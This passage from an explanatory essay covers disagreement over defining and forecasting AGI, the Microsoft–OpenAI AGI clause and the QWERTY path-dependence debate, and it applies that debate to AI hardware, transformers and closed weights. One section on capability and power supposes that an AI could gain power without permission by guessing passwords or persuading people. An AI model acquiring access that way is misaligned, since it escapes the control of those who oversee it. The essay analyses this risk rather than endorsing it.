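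The lower numbers aren't clearly better. When the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, which suggests that they meant "very unlikely" rather than a particular figure. But examples can help. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies from a bee or wasp sting. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. No such statistics exist for extinction, so nobody can check which of the public's answers was closer.

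At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't repeated the experiment with experts. Experts may be harder to sway, because many already have an opinion about the risk and more practice with probabilities. But even if the effect were a thousand times weaker among experts, it would still change their answers by a factor of 600.

Estimates of "human extinction by 2100" were unstable even though that endpoint is about as clear as one can be. Critics who blame unstable probabilities on the way people define AGI are right about the gap between tasks and occupations, but some of the instability comes from the difficulty of estimating the probability of rare events. A forecaster who studied the path to AGI would have the same difficulty with any unlikely step along it.

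### Newer surveys and the votes that settle them

One way to get steadier answers is to write a tighter definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
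- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by then is only about 80% × 50% = 40%. Experts gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, which makes 80% × 75% = 60% overall. The date at which AGI becomes more likely than not therefore lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of two different questions.)

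The institute defined AGI carefully but didn't specify a test for whether a system met the definition. Instead, panellists had to predict whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The panel's opinion would settle the question, but the panel could agree before AGI existed or only some time after.

People also confuse predictions of what a panel will say with predictions of what will happen. In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists to predict how many of them would say that reality had come closest to a scenario of rapid AI progress. The institute first presented their answer, 23%, as the experts' probability of rapid progress, but expecting 23% of a panel to choose a scenario is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance. After criticism of the kind made in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert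 AI Panel" survey* (2025), the institute reworded its report.

Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents to its 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The word "cognitive" excludes plumbing and surgery, which could partly explain why this date is earlier than those Grace and colleagues found. But the surveys were also two years apart and had different respondents, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the wording.

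Track records don't show who is right either. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will follow.

### A wargame with an undefined AGI

Officials may have to act before anyone agrees on a definition of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a wargame in which RAND, an American research organisation, explored this problem. RAND ran the game six times, with participants playing senior advisers to the US President. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that represented AGI and asked for government support.

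Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

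*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a later RAND report, describes the recommendations as varying "dramatically" with the definition. The summary by Predd and colleagues is more cautious and gives no figures. The recommendations may also have influenced the definitions, since an adviser who already wanted to race China had a reason to think of AGI as something worth racing for.

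Either way, the participants needed answers to questions that the word "AGI" had obscured, such as what the company's system could do and how long a rival would take to copy it. An engineer who had tested the system would have helped them more than a more precise definition, though the definition might have helped a little.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and much more later. In return, it received rights to OpenAI's technology, except for AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

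OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR's *AGI* quotes, already defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is good enough for a mission statement, but a contract needs to specify what counts as "most" work and how to measure it. OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI early, since it could then keep its best technology to itself, while Microsoft stood to gain from denying that AGI existed.

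In December 2024, press reports based on leaked documents revealed a financial test under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues against building AGI, gives the figure as revenue. That test would be much easier to meet, because a company can take in $100 billion and still lose money.

Profits are far easier to check than intelligence, but they depend on prices, competitors and advertising as well as on the technology. A fairly ordinary assistant with billions of subscribers might pass the contract's profit test, and a system that cured every cancer would fail it if OpenAI gave the cures away.

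Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models that came after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

The panel took the decision away from a company with an interest in the result, but didn't make it any clearer, because the announcement included no definition for the panel to apply. A panel can still reach a verdict without one, just as juries find drivers careless without agreeing on an exact definition of carelessness. However, outsiders have very little basis for predicting the verdict.

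The dates did more to remove the uncertainty. For the rights to the technology, the two companies had found it easier to agree on dates than on a definition of AGI. Under the new terms, Microsoft could no longer lose the models and products it sold to customers in a dispute about AGI, because its rights to them lasted until 2032 whether or not anyone had built it. The rights to the research methods would also end by a fixed date, even if AGI never came. The agreement to share revenue would last until the panel confirmed AGI, however long that took, so the panel's verdict could still be worth a lot of money.

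### Why AGI might be recognisable only afterwards

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the charter's definition has a more basic problem than careless drafting, because it describes the state of the world and not a property of an AI system. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people. They say society shouldn't and won't allow this, so AI can't fully replace medical researchers however capable it becomes. No laboratory test could show that a system meets the charter's definition, because meeting it depends on laws, habits and organisations outside the laboratory.

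People could therefore recognise AGI of this kind only in retrospect, after businesses had tried it in most kinds of work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody at the first nuclear test needed a panel of experts to confirm that the bomb had gone off, and its effects on the war and world politics soon followed.

Definitions based on a system's behaviour avoid this problem, because researchers can test behaviour before anyone uses the system. But Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers then build systems to do well on the tests, which may not make them useful for anything else. The effects of AI matter more than test scores, but they are hard to measure in advance.

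They conclude that AGI is not a milestone, and that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. The Microsoft contract is a counterexample, though a small one. Under the original terms, Microsoft could have lost its rights to the new technology overnight after such an announcement. But this would have happened only because of the contract, which could have tied the same loss to an event unrelated to AI.

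The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports a similar view from a meeting of national security and AI experts that included two members of the House of Representatives, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Participants broadly agreed that the risks emerge as AI systems gain abilities such as stronger reasoning, and don't depend on a single technological milestone.

The comparison with bombs also leaves out the time between building a technology and seeing its wider effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates three stages: a capability exists, companies put it into widely used products, and it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Waiting for measurable effects may be reasonable for employment policy, but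 it would be dangerous with an AI that could help design a virus, because one laboratory with one copy could do the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing for economic effects than for dangers that need only a few users.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about loss of control. They define capability as the capacity to solve particular tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment. They argue that capability belongs to the system, but people decide how much power to give it. For example, an accountant who can find every error in a company's books still can't move its money without access to the bank account.

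They accuse many writers of conflating the two. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels, and also to order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people. Proving theorems and writing novels are capabilities, but whoever controls the budget decides whether the system may order materials.

Arguments that go straight from "smarter than people" to "in charge of people" mistakenly ignore this distinction. Policymakers can also act on it without a date for AGI, since they can limit an AI's access to money, laboratories and other computers at any level of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will have strong reasons to keep AI under supervision, and want regulation to add to those reasons where necessary.

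The line between capability and power is not sharp, however. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a language model may be mediocre at chess on its own but superhuman if it can download a chess program. Internet access is part of the model's environment, yet it changes which tasks the model can solve. Capability can also turn into power without anyone's permission. An accountant who is good enough at guessing passwords can get into the bank account without being given access, and one who is persuasive enough can talk someone else into making the transfer.

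People also have reasons to hand over power as AI gets better. Checking every decision of a system that is nearly always right is slow and expensive, and a rival that stops checking will be faster. Whether businesses will resist this temptation is an empirical question, so it can't be answered from the definition of capability.

### Toner's fuzzy cloud

Toner is kinder to the term "AGI" and thinks it used to be useful. Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, AI systems did one thing each, such as recognising postcodes or filtering spam, and all the ideas in the cloud were a long way off, so the term pointed in a clear enough direction. Today's systems are inside the cloud, where they satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. The term is like a road sign to London, which is helpful in Edinburgh but useless to someone in central London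 looking for a dentist.

Toner thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was not as good as people in most ways, but it was clearly general in a way earlier systems were not. Since then, serious people have said several times that AGI has arrived, while others have said it is at least a decade away.

This wouldn't matter much if AI had improved evenly, because it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Suppose work consisted of ten kinds of task. If AI overtook people at all ten in 2030, then "most tasks", "90% of tasks" and "every task" would all give the same date. If it instead overtook people at six in 2026, three more in 2032 and the last in 2060, the three definitions would give 2026, 2032 and 2060 respectively.

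Real AI is much closer to the uneven case, as GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories suggests. A person with the same gap might write an excellent report on Monday and need to be reintroduced to their colleagues on Tuesday. An AI system with this gap could outperform people on many separate tasks and still be unable to do a job that depends on learning from last week's mistakes.

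Jaggedness also limits what forecasters can learn from a single date, even when the definition is precise. The institute's 2026 definition requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one unsolved problem in a single occupation could delay "AGI" for years after AI had transformed all the others. In that case, a forecaster interested in unemployment or the safety of power grids would need a different date.

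### Scores and specific thresholds

One reply to these critics is that AGI can be measured. A contract could end certain rights when a system scores 100% on the test from Hendrycks and colleagues, and survey respondents could predict the year of that score without guessing how a panel would vote. Using the levels from Morris and colleagues, researchers could ask survey respondents separately about AI that matches the median skilled adult and AI that outperforms 99% of skilled adults. Their scheme also grades autonomy, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. This partly answers the complaint about capability and power, because a system can have a high grade for ability and a low one for autonomy.

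These proposals handle vagueness well, but they don't overcome Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that we can infer little about a system's effects from its score. We shouldn't expect anything dramatic to happen on the day a score goes from 99% to 100%. A contract could still use the score, since the parties only need a rule they can both check, but a government that wants to know when to worry needs a reason to connect the score with some danger.

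Toner would replace AGI with milestones that each matter for a specific reason. Fully automated AI research matters because it could lead to an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent job losses, because it could learn any new work as quickly as the people it had displaced. AI that could run its own power stations and chip factories would no longer need people. Each milestone might arrive without the others, and each calls for different preparations.

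Some surveys have begun to work this way. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would happen to AI progress and to society if AI systems reached certain hypothetical levels of ability in AI research, rather than when AGI would arrive. With so few people this was only a pilot, but the answers can show whether two forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what the improvement would do. The institute later put questions about AI research to its larger panel, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

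Specific questions also let forecasters find out sooner that they are wrong, whereas someone who forecasts AGI for 2050 may wait decades. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was only 18 minutes short of the median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

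People can still disagree about whether a narrower threshold has been met. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. OpenAI may already have crossed this threshold, since its agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour, or about 76% of the total (3.1 out of 4.1). But people there still make the main decisions, and anyone who gives those decisions most of the weight could put the automated share well below half. The two sides would at least know what they disagreed about, and OpenAI's records of who did what could help settle it.

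## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over path dependence

Toner's proposed milestones describe the development of AI more closely than a single date for AGI does, but they don't show that the route affects where AI ends up. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether the route affects the outcome for other technologies, and their standard example is the typewriter keyboard.

### How QWERTY became the standard

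Computers don't require the top row of letters to read QWERTYUIOP. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer. Each key on Sholes's typewriter swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper, and bars that followed each other too quickly tended to jam. The typist also couldn't see the printing without lifting the carriage. Sholes began with an alphabetical keyboard and rearranged it by trial and error to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and within months its mechanics had largely settled the layout.

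QWERTY's early lead was small. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival manufacturers built machines without the type bars that could jam, and some used a layout called the Ideal, whose main row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY too.

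David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Three things then worked in QWERTY's favour:

- A typist's skill was useful only on a matching machine.
- The more offices had QWERTY machines, the more sense it made to learn QWERTY, and the more typists knew it, the more sense it made to buy one.
- Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily change their habits.

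It therefore paid to adapt the machines to the typists. David concluded that competition had pushed the industry too early into "the wrong system". The main evidence that it was wrong came from a layout that August Dvorak designed in the 1930s. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the Dvorak keyboard seemed to make typists so much faster that the gain would repay the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

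### Arthur's two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out a mathematical version of the idea. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. At first they drive on both sides, but once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it. The winning side needn't be the better one, and a dog running into the road at the right moment might have changed the result. The published paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), is now the usual reference for the model that follows.

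Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, choose A or B, and keep it. Half of them are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. They arrive in random order. Both technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, perhaps because manufacturers learn from experience. An R-type's payoffs are:

- from A: a + r × n(A)
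- from B: b + r × n(B)

Here n(A) and n(B) are how many people have already chosen each technology, and r is the value that each earlier adopter adds. Since R-types prefer A, a is greater than b. An R-type will choose B only when B's lead, n(B) − n(A), exceeds (a − b)/r. The same reasoning applies to S-types, with the preferences reversed.

Suppose each adopter initially values their preferred technology at 20 and the other at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. R-types prefer A and S-types prefer B. Once B leads by 10 adopters, an R-type values both equally. If ties go to the leader, R-types then choose B, as S-types already do, so B's lead can only grow and A never gets another adopter. Likewise, A wins if it leads by 10 first.

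Until then, each R-type who arrives increases A's lead by one and each S-type reduces it by one, with equal probability. The lead is a random walk, like the winnings of someone who bets £1 on each toss of a coin, and it stops when it reaches a barrier at +10 or −10. If d is A's current lead, A's chance of winning is:

P(d) = (d + 10)/20

This is because A's chance at every step must be the average of its chances after one step up and one step down. Its chance therefore rises in a straight line from 0 at one barrier to 1 at the other.

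| A's lead | A's chance of winning | Average number of further adopters before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 25% | 75 |
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 5 | 75% | 75 |
| 9 | 95% | 19 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

Stronger preferences still improve a technology's odds, but they don't guarantee that it wins. If R-types liked A three times as strongly, B would need a lead of 30 before they chose it, while A would still need a lead of only 10 before S-types chose it. A's chance of winning at the start would then be 30/40, or 75%.

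The result depends on payoffs that rise with adoption. If they stay constant, R-types always choose A, S-types always choose B, and each technology ends up with about half the market. If they fall, the market also splits evenly, because people switch to the less-used technology when it falls too far behind. Hydroelectric power is an example of falling payoffs, since the best sites for dams are used first. Both cases are examples of convergence, since the order of arrival stops mattering in the long run. Arthur adds that two technologies with rising payoffs can still share a market if the gains from adoption eventually level off.

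### The Pólya urn

David compares the competition between keyboards to a Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn becomes two-thirds red, so the next ball is more likely to be red.

The share of red balls eventually settles down, but it can settle anywhere. With this starting mixture, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Neither colour has to win outright, whereas in Arthur's model one technology eventually takes every new customer. (David also mentions a more general urn with stronger feedback, in which one colour's share does approach 100%.)

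Early draws from the simple urn matter far more than later ones, so a small early event can have a larger effect than a big late one. The first draw moves the share of red from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. Even adding ten red balls to an urn that already held 500 of each colour would raise the share by only half a point.

In Arthur's model, by contrast, each new adopter changes A's chance of winning by five percentage points, whether they are the first or the eightieth, as long as neither technology has reached its barrier. But after B has won, even a thousand R-types in a row wouldn't bring A back. Someone who wanted to influence the urn should therefore act as soon as possible, because each delay reduces their influence, while someone who wanted to influence Arthur's market would only have to act before a technology won, though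 they might not know when that would be.

The outcomes of both processes still have probabilities. Before the first draw, there is a 10% chance that red's final share will be below 10%. In Arthur's model, anyone who knows the barriers can calculate that A has a 50% chance of winning at the start and a 75% chance once it leads by 5. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) defines a random process as path dependent if the probabilities of its long-run outcomes change as a result of its own history.

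Critics of endpoint definitions can't get stable probabilities just by studying the path, because their forecasts then depend on how the process works and how far it has got. If a forecaster knows that A leads by 5 but not where the barriers are, A's chance is 92% with barriers at 6 and 58% with barriers at 30. Studying the path still helps if evidence about barriers is easier to find than evidence about endpoints. For example, a researcher could ask users how much better a rival product would have to be before they switched.

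### The missing Navy study

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. Their popular version of the argument, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), describes how they looked for the Navy study in one library after another before getting a copy from an organisation called Dvorak International.

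In the Navy study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18, who had extra training on QWERTY, started at 29 words a minute and gained 28%. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Typists improve during their first four tests, so averaging them hides some of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. Dvorak held the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

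A government study by Earle Strong in 1956 found the opposite. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice on Dvorak, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. The sample was small, but Strong's comparison was much fairer than the Navy's.

Liebowitz and Margolis also reject the story that QWERTY won because of one typing contest. Frank McGurrin, a stenographer and supposedly the world's only touch typist, won a famous victory on a Remington in Cincinnati in 1888. But typing contests were common, and Remington's rivals did well in them. Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes in Brooklyn the next year on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as evidence that QWERTY beat serious competition. The same evidence also supports part of David's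 case, since a different keyboard could plausibly have won.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Even if QWERTY were worse, it might not follow that anybody had made a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, distinguish three degrees:

- In the first degree, an early choice persists but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left as a child may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
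- In the second degree, people later regret a choice, but it was reasonable given what anyone could have known when they made it.
- In the third degree, the outcome is inefficient and remediable. A better arrangement was feasible, people could have recognised it, and the benefits of changing would have exceeded all the costs.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees of path dependence are common. They count only the third as a market failure, and find no convincing examples of it in private markets. They are less confident that it is absent from laws and governments, where nobody can simply profit by selling a better alternative.

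Their doubts about the third degree are partly theoretical. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 20 once 100 people have adopted it, while B starts at 4 and rises to 34. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, and each later adopter chooses it too. With 100 adopters, everyone ends up with 20 instead of 34, a total loss of 1,400.

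Liebowitz and Margolis answer that a company that owned B could profit by paying early customers to choose it, which would prevent this. B would match A's starting value of 10 after 20 adoptions, and the payments needed until then would total only about 63. A's owner could offer payments too, but would have less to gain. Early customers might choose B without payment if they expected enough others to join them.

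This argument works well when somebody owns the better technology, can raise the money, and knows roughly how valuable it will become. It is weaker when the payoffs become clear only after years of use. Liebowitz and Margolis would classify many such cases as second-degree path dependence. That may be a fair judgment of the people who made the choice, but it doesn't reduce the consequences for the people affected.

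The competition between video formats supports them better. Sony's Beta reached the market two years before VHS, but its tapes originally held only an hour, too short for a film or a football game. VHS tapes held more, and home users soon switched to them. Beta lost despite its head start because VHS was better at something people cared about.

### The replies

David's main reply is that the critics have confused path dependence with inefficiency. A process can depend on its history and still lead to a good outcome. In the example with barriers at 10, history decides whether A or B wins, but neither result is better overall, because R-types are happier if A wins, S-types are happier if B wins, and there are equal numbers of both.

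Some sceptics had asked why a company with thousands of typists hadn't switched to Dvorak if it was so much better. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls this circular, because it tries to show that markets made no mistake by assuming that they correct their mistakes. The sceptics' question is stronger than that, because a company could retrain its own typists without waiting for anyone else to switch. David had suggested in 1985 that employers didn't want to pay for skills that typists could take to another job, but an office full of QWERTY machines would have had little reason to poach a Dvorak typist. If retraining really paid for itself in ten days, some large employer should have noticed, but employers could easily have missed a gain of a few percent.

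A stronger reply is that living with old choices costs money. Many programs written in the twentieth century stored years as two digits, and companies had to repair them before 2000. David estimated that this would cost about $300 billion. Each repair was sensible, because repairing an old program was usually cheaper than starting again. But an economist who asks only whether switching is worthwhile now will leave out what people have already spent on making a bad choice tolerable.

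Experiments have favoured the critics. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009), people in a laboratory chose between competing platforms, one of which was clearly inferior. According to the summary quoted in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009), they never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty contests, even when it had a substantial head start. If markets got stuck one time in twenty, and the contests were independent, the chance of seeing no such case in sixty would be only about 5%. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) also found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality.

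The economist Tom Bozzo (2009) objected that the payoffs in the first experiment didn't fit some important kinds of feedback, such as when a technology improves as people use it. He thinks it would be easy to choose payoffs that led to lock-in. If so, the experiments show that a head start alone often doesn't lead to lock-in, but they can't show how often real markets have payoffs that would make it do so.

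The newest work on the keyboard, Galbraith and Kay's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), explains that neighbouring bars on Sholes's machine were the most likely to jam, so he needed them to carry letters that rarely follow each other in English. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, letters on neighbouring bars follow each other only 146 times with QWERTY, or about once every thousand words. With Dvorak's layout they would do so 2,358 times, or about once every 61 words. Galbraith and Kay also read about 600 letters and other documents from the collection of Sholes's partner, and found that the inventors cared a great deal about typing speed. This contradicts the common belief that they designed QWERTY to slow typists down.

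Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY was neither an accident nor a case of path dependence. They make a good case for the first claim, but the second doesn't follow from it. Arthur thought the most common form of lock-in began with a technology that people adopted for good reasons and kept after those reasons had gone. Jamming typebars were a good reason to choose QWERTY in 1873, but laptops have no typebars. Galbraith and Kay therefore need a separate explanation for QWERTY's survival. They argue that it makes good use of alternating hands, which speeds up typing, and that most people type too slowly to benefit from a different layout. Computer users can also rearrange their keys with free software, but very few do.

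If they are right, QWERTY has survived mostly because it is good enough. But free software removes only the cost of changing the machine. Someone who learns Dvorak still has to practise for weeks and then cope with other people's QWERTY keyboards.

### What a claim of path dependence must show

A convincing claim needs evidence of three things, and QWERTY doesn't do equally well on all of them.

First, other outcomes must have been possible. David asks for several feasible paths, each of which would have lasted once taken. For the keyboard, the contest results and the commercial success of rival machines in the 1880s are decent evidence that another layout could have won. Without this kind of evidence, a historian can't tell whether a small early event changed the outcome.

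Second, an early lead must reinforce itself. QWERTY's did, because typists learned the keyboard that offices owned and offices bought the keyboard that typists knew. Lasting a long time isn't enough to show path dependence, because a technology may last on its merits. Those merits are hard to judge afterwards if the technology improves with use. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have rivalled petrol ones if engineers had put as much work into them, so comparing a modern petrol engine with a steam engine from 1900 would prove very little. Keyboards are unusually easy to compare because a layout stays the same however many people use it.

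Third, switching must be costly. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the usual condition, which is that people will keep an old technology unless the present value of the gains from a new one exceeds the cost of switching. Strong's typists needed at least 100 hours to regain their old speeds. In a small 1973 study at Western Electric, typists who had practised on Dvorak for about 100 hours were 2.6% faster than they had been on QWERTY. At that rate, someone who types for two hours a day would save about three minutes a day and need roughly eight working years to recover the 100 hours. An adult who already knows QWERTY is therefore right to keep it, even if Dvorak is slightly better.

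A child who has never typed has no old habit to unlearn, so learning a different layout takes much less effort than it would for an experienced typist. If schools still teach QWERTY, the effort of retraining can't be the whole explanation for its survival. Either children benefit from learning the same layout as everyone else, or the alternatives aren't enough of an improvement to justify switching.

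None of these tests requires the outcome to be bad. Showing that QWERTY was also a mistake would take evidence that another keyboard would have been better by enough to matter, and that evidence is still weak.

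## How far past choices steer AI development

The same three tests (whether something else could have won, whether the early lead reinforced itself, and whether switching is hard) apply to AI as well as to keyboards. Three early choices might have steered AI development ever since. Researchers trained their programs on graphics chips, they settled on one type of neural network and trained it on human writing, and OpenAI decided to keep its strongest language model private.

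### Graphics chips and the hardware lottery

Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, which require a huge number of simple calculations at once to draw each frame. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, happen to need the same kind of arithmetic. These networks had been a marginal part of AI research for decades when, in 2012, one called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest after training on graphics chips.

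In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" to describe when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas can also look like failures because the available hardware and software don't suit them.

A winning approach can then gain a further advantage. Once neural networks were profitable, chipmakers began designing chips for them, and Hooker warned that specialised chips make it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path". *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this warning to programs that generate text. Today's chips suit transformers, which usually write one word after another, so companies may neglect text diffusion, which starts with a rough version of the whole passage and refines it. Diffusion might be better in the long run,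 but a fair comparison would need chips that suited it equally well. Fletcher and Khan add that Nvidia supplies so many of the leading companies that its decisions about what to support limit which designs those companies can realistically try.

Researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write programs for new types of chip before the chips are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them. This influence makes the hardware lottery less final. But the researchers and customers who use the most popular methods probably have the most influence over the next chip, because there are more of them.

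The hardware available in the 2010s may have affected when neural networks won more than whether they did, though nobody can test this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who looked back over seventy years of AI research and found that general methods able to use more computing power had eventually beaten specialised ones in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If this pattern is reliable, programs that learn from large amounts of data would probably have won on any hardware that kept getting faster. But chips that were good at long chains of dependent steps and poor at doing many things at once could have favoured another kind of learning, and so led to quite different programs.

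### Transformers and human text

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a type of neural network that calculates how strongly each word in a passage relates to the others. GPT, Claude and Gemini are all based on it.

Transformers had serious competitors. For images, they overtook convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belonged to, only when researchers trained transformers on far more than the million pictures in the standard collection. Someone who compared the two on a million pictures would have been right, at the time, to choose the convolutional network.

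Success then brought in money and people. According to the DeepMind paper, the cost of training the most advanced systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, or about 1,100-fold over the eight years. Companies plan this spending well ahead and build data centres for the current methods. In 2023, AI courses on Coursera had 6.8 million enrolments, and most of those students presumably learned the current methods. A company whose models keep improving has little reason to fund research on an unproven alternative, especially since its data centres could be unsuited to the alternative if it worked.

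Fletcher and Khan think people matter as much as money. They map the careers of about 60 leading figures at around 40 organisations, and find that most of the important connections run through OpenAI and, before that, the research group Google Brain. They suggest that when a few companies keep hiring from one another, they end up with similar designs, tests and ideas about safety.

This is plausible, but Fletcher and Khan offer it as a hypothesis. Their map can't show that AI research has become narrower, because a map of the people who built large language models will naturally be full of people who believe in them. To measure narrowing, someone would have to count how much money, or how many papers, went to each approach in each year. The map also includes an exception, Yann LeCun, who has long doubted that bigger transformers are the way forward and left Meta in January 2026 to start a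 company that will try a different approach.

Replacing the whole method is expensive, but changing parts of it costs much less. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports that a new mechanism for relating words to one another, along with other changes, made its Kimi K3 model about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as the previous version. Rising costs could eventually encourage a bigger change, because a company that must spend ten times as much on each new model has more to gain from a cheaper method. The DeepMind paper acknowledges this but still predicts that the current approach will attract the vast majority of research money.

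The dependence on human writing looks less firm. DeepMind's Go program first learned from human games, but later versions became superhuman purely by playing against themselves. Language models have begun to move in the same direction. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which the model practised hundreds of kinds of task and was rewarded for success. Unlike the later Go programs, which began with only the rules, K3.1 Pro still began as a model of human text.

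### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and pass it on. In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 to itself and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. OpenAI said it did this for safety, because it could respond to misuse and would find it hard to restrict access once the weights were public. Fletcher and Khan also consider this OpenAI's most consequential commercial decision, because it let the company set prices, collect data on how people used the model, and build a base of customers who would find it awkward to leave.

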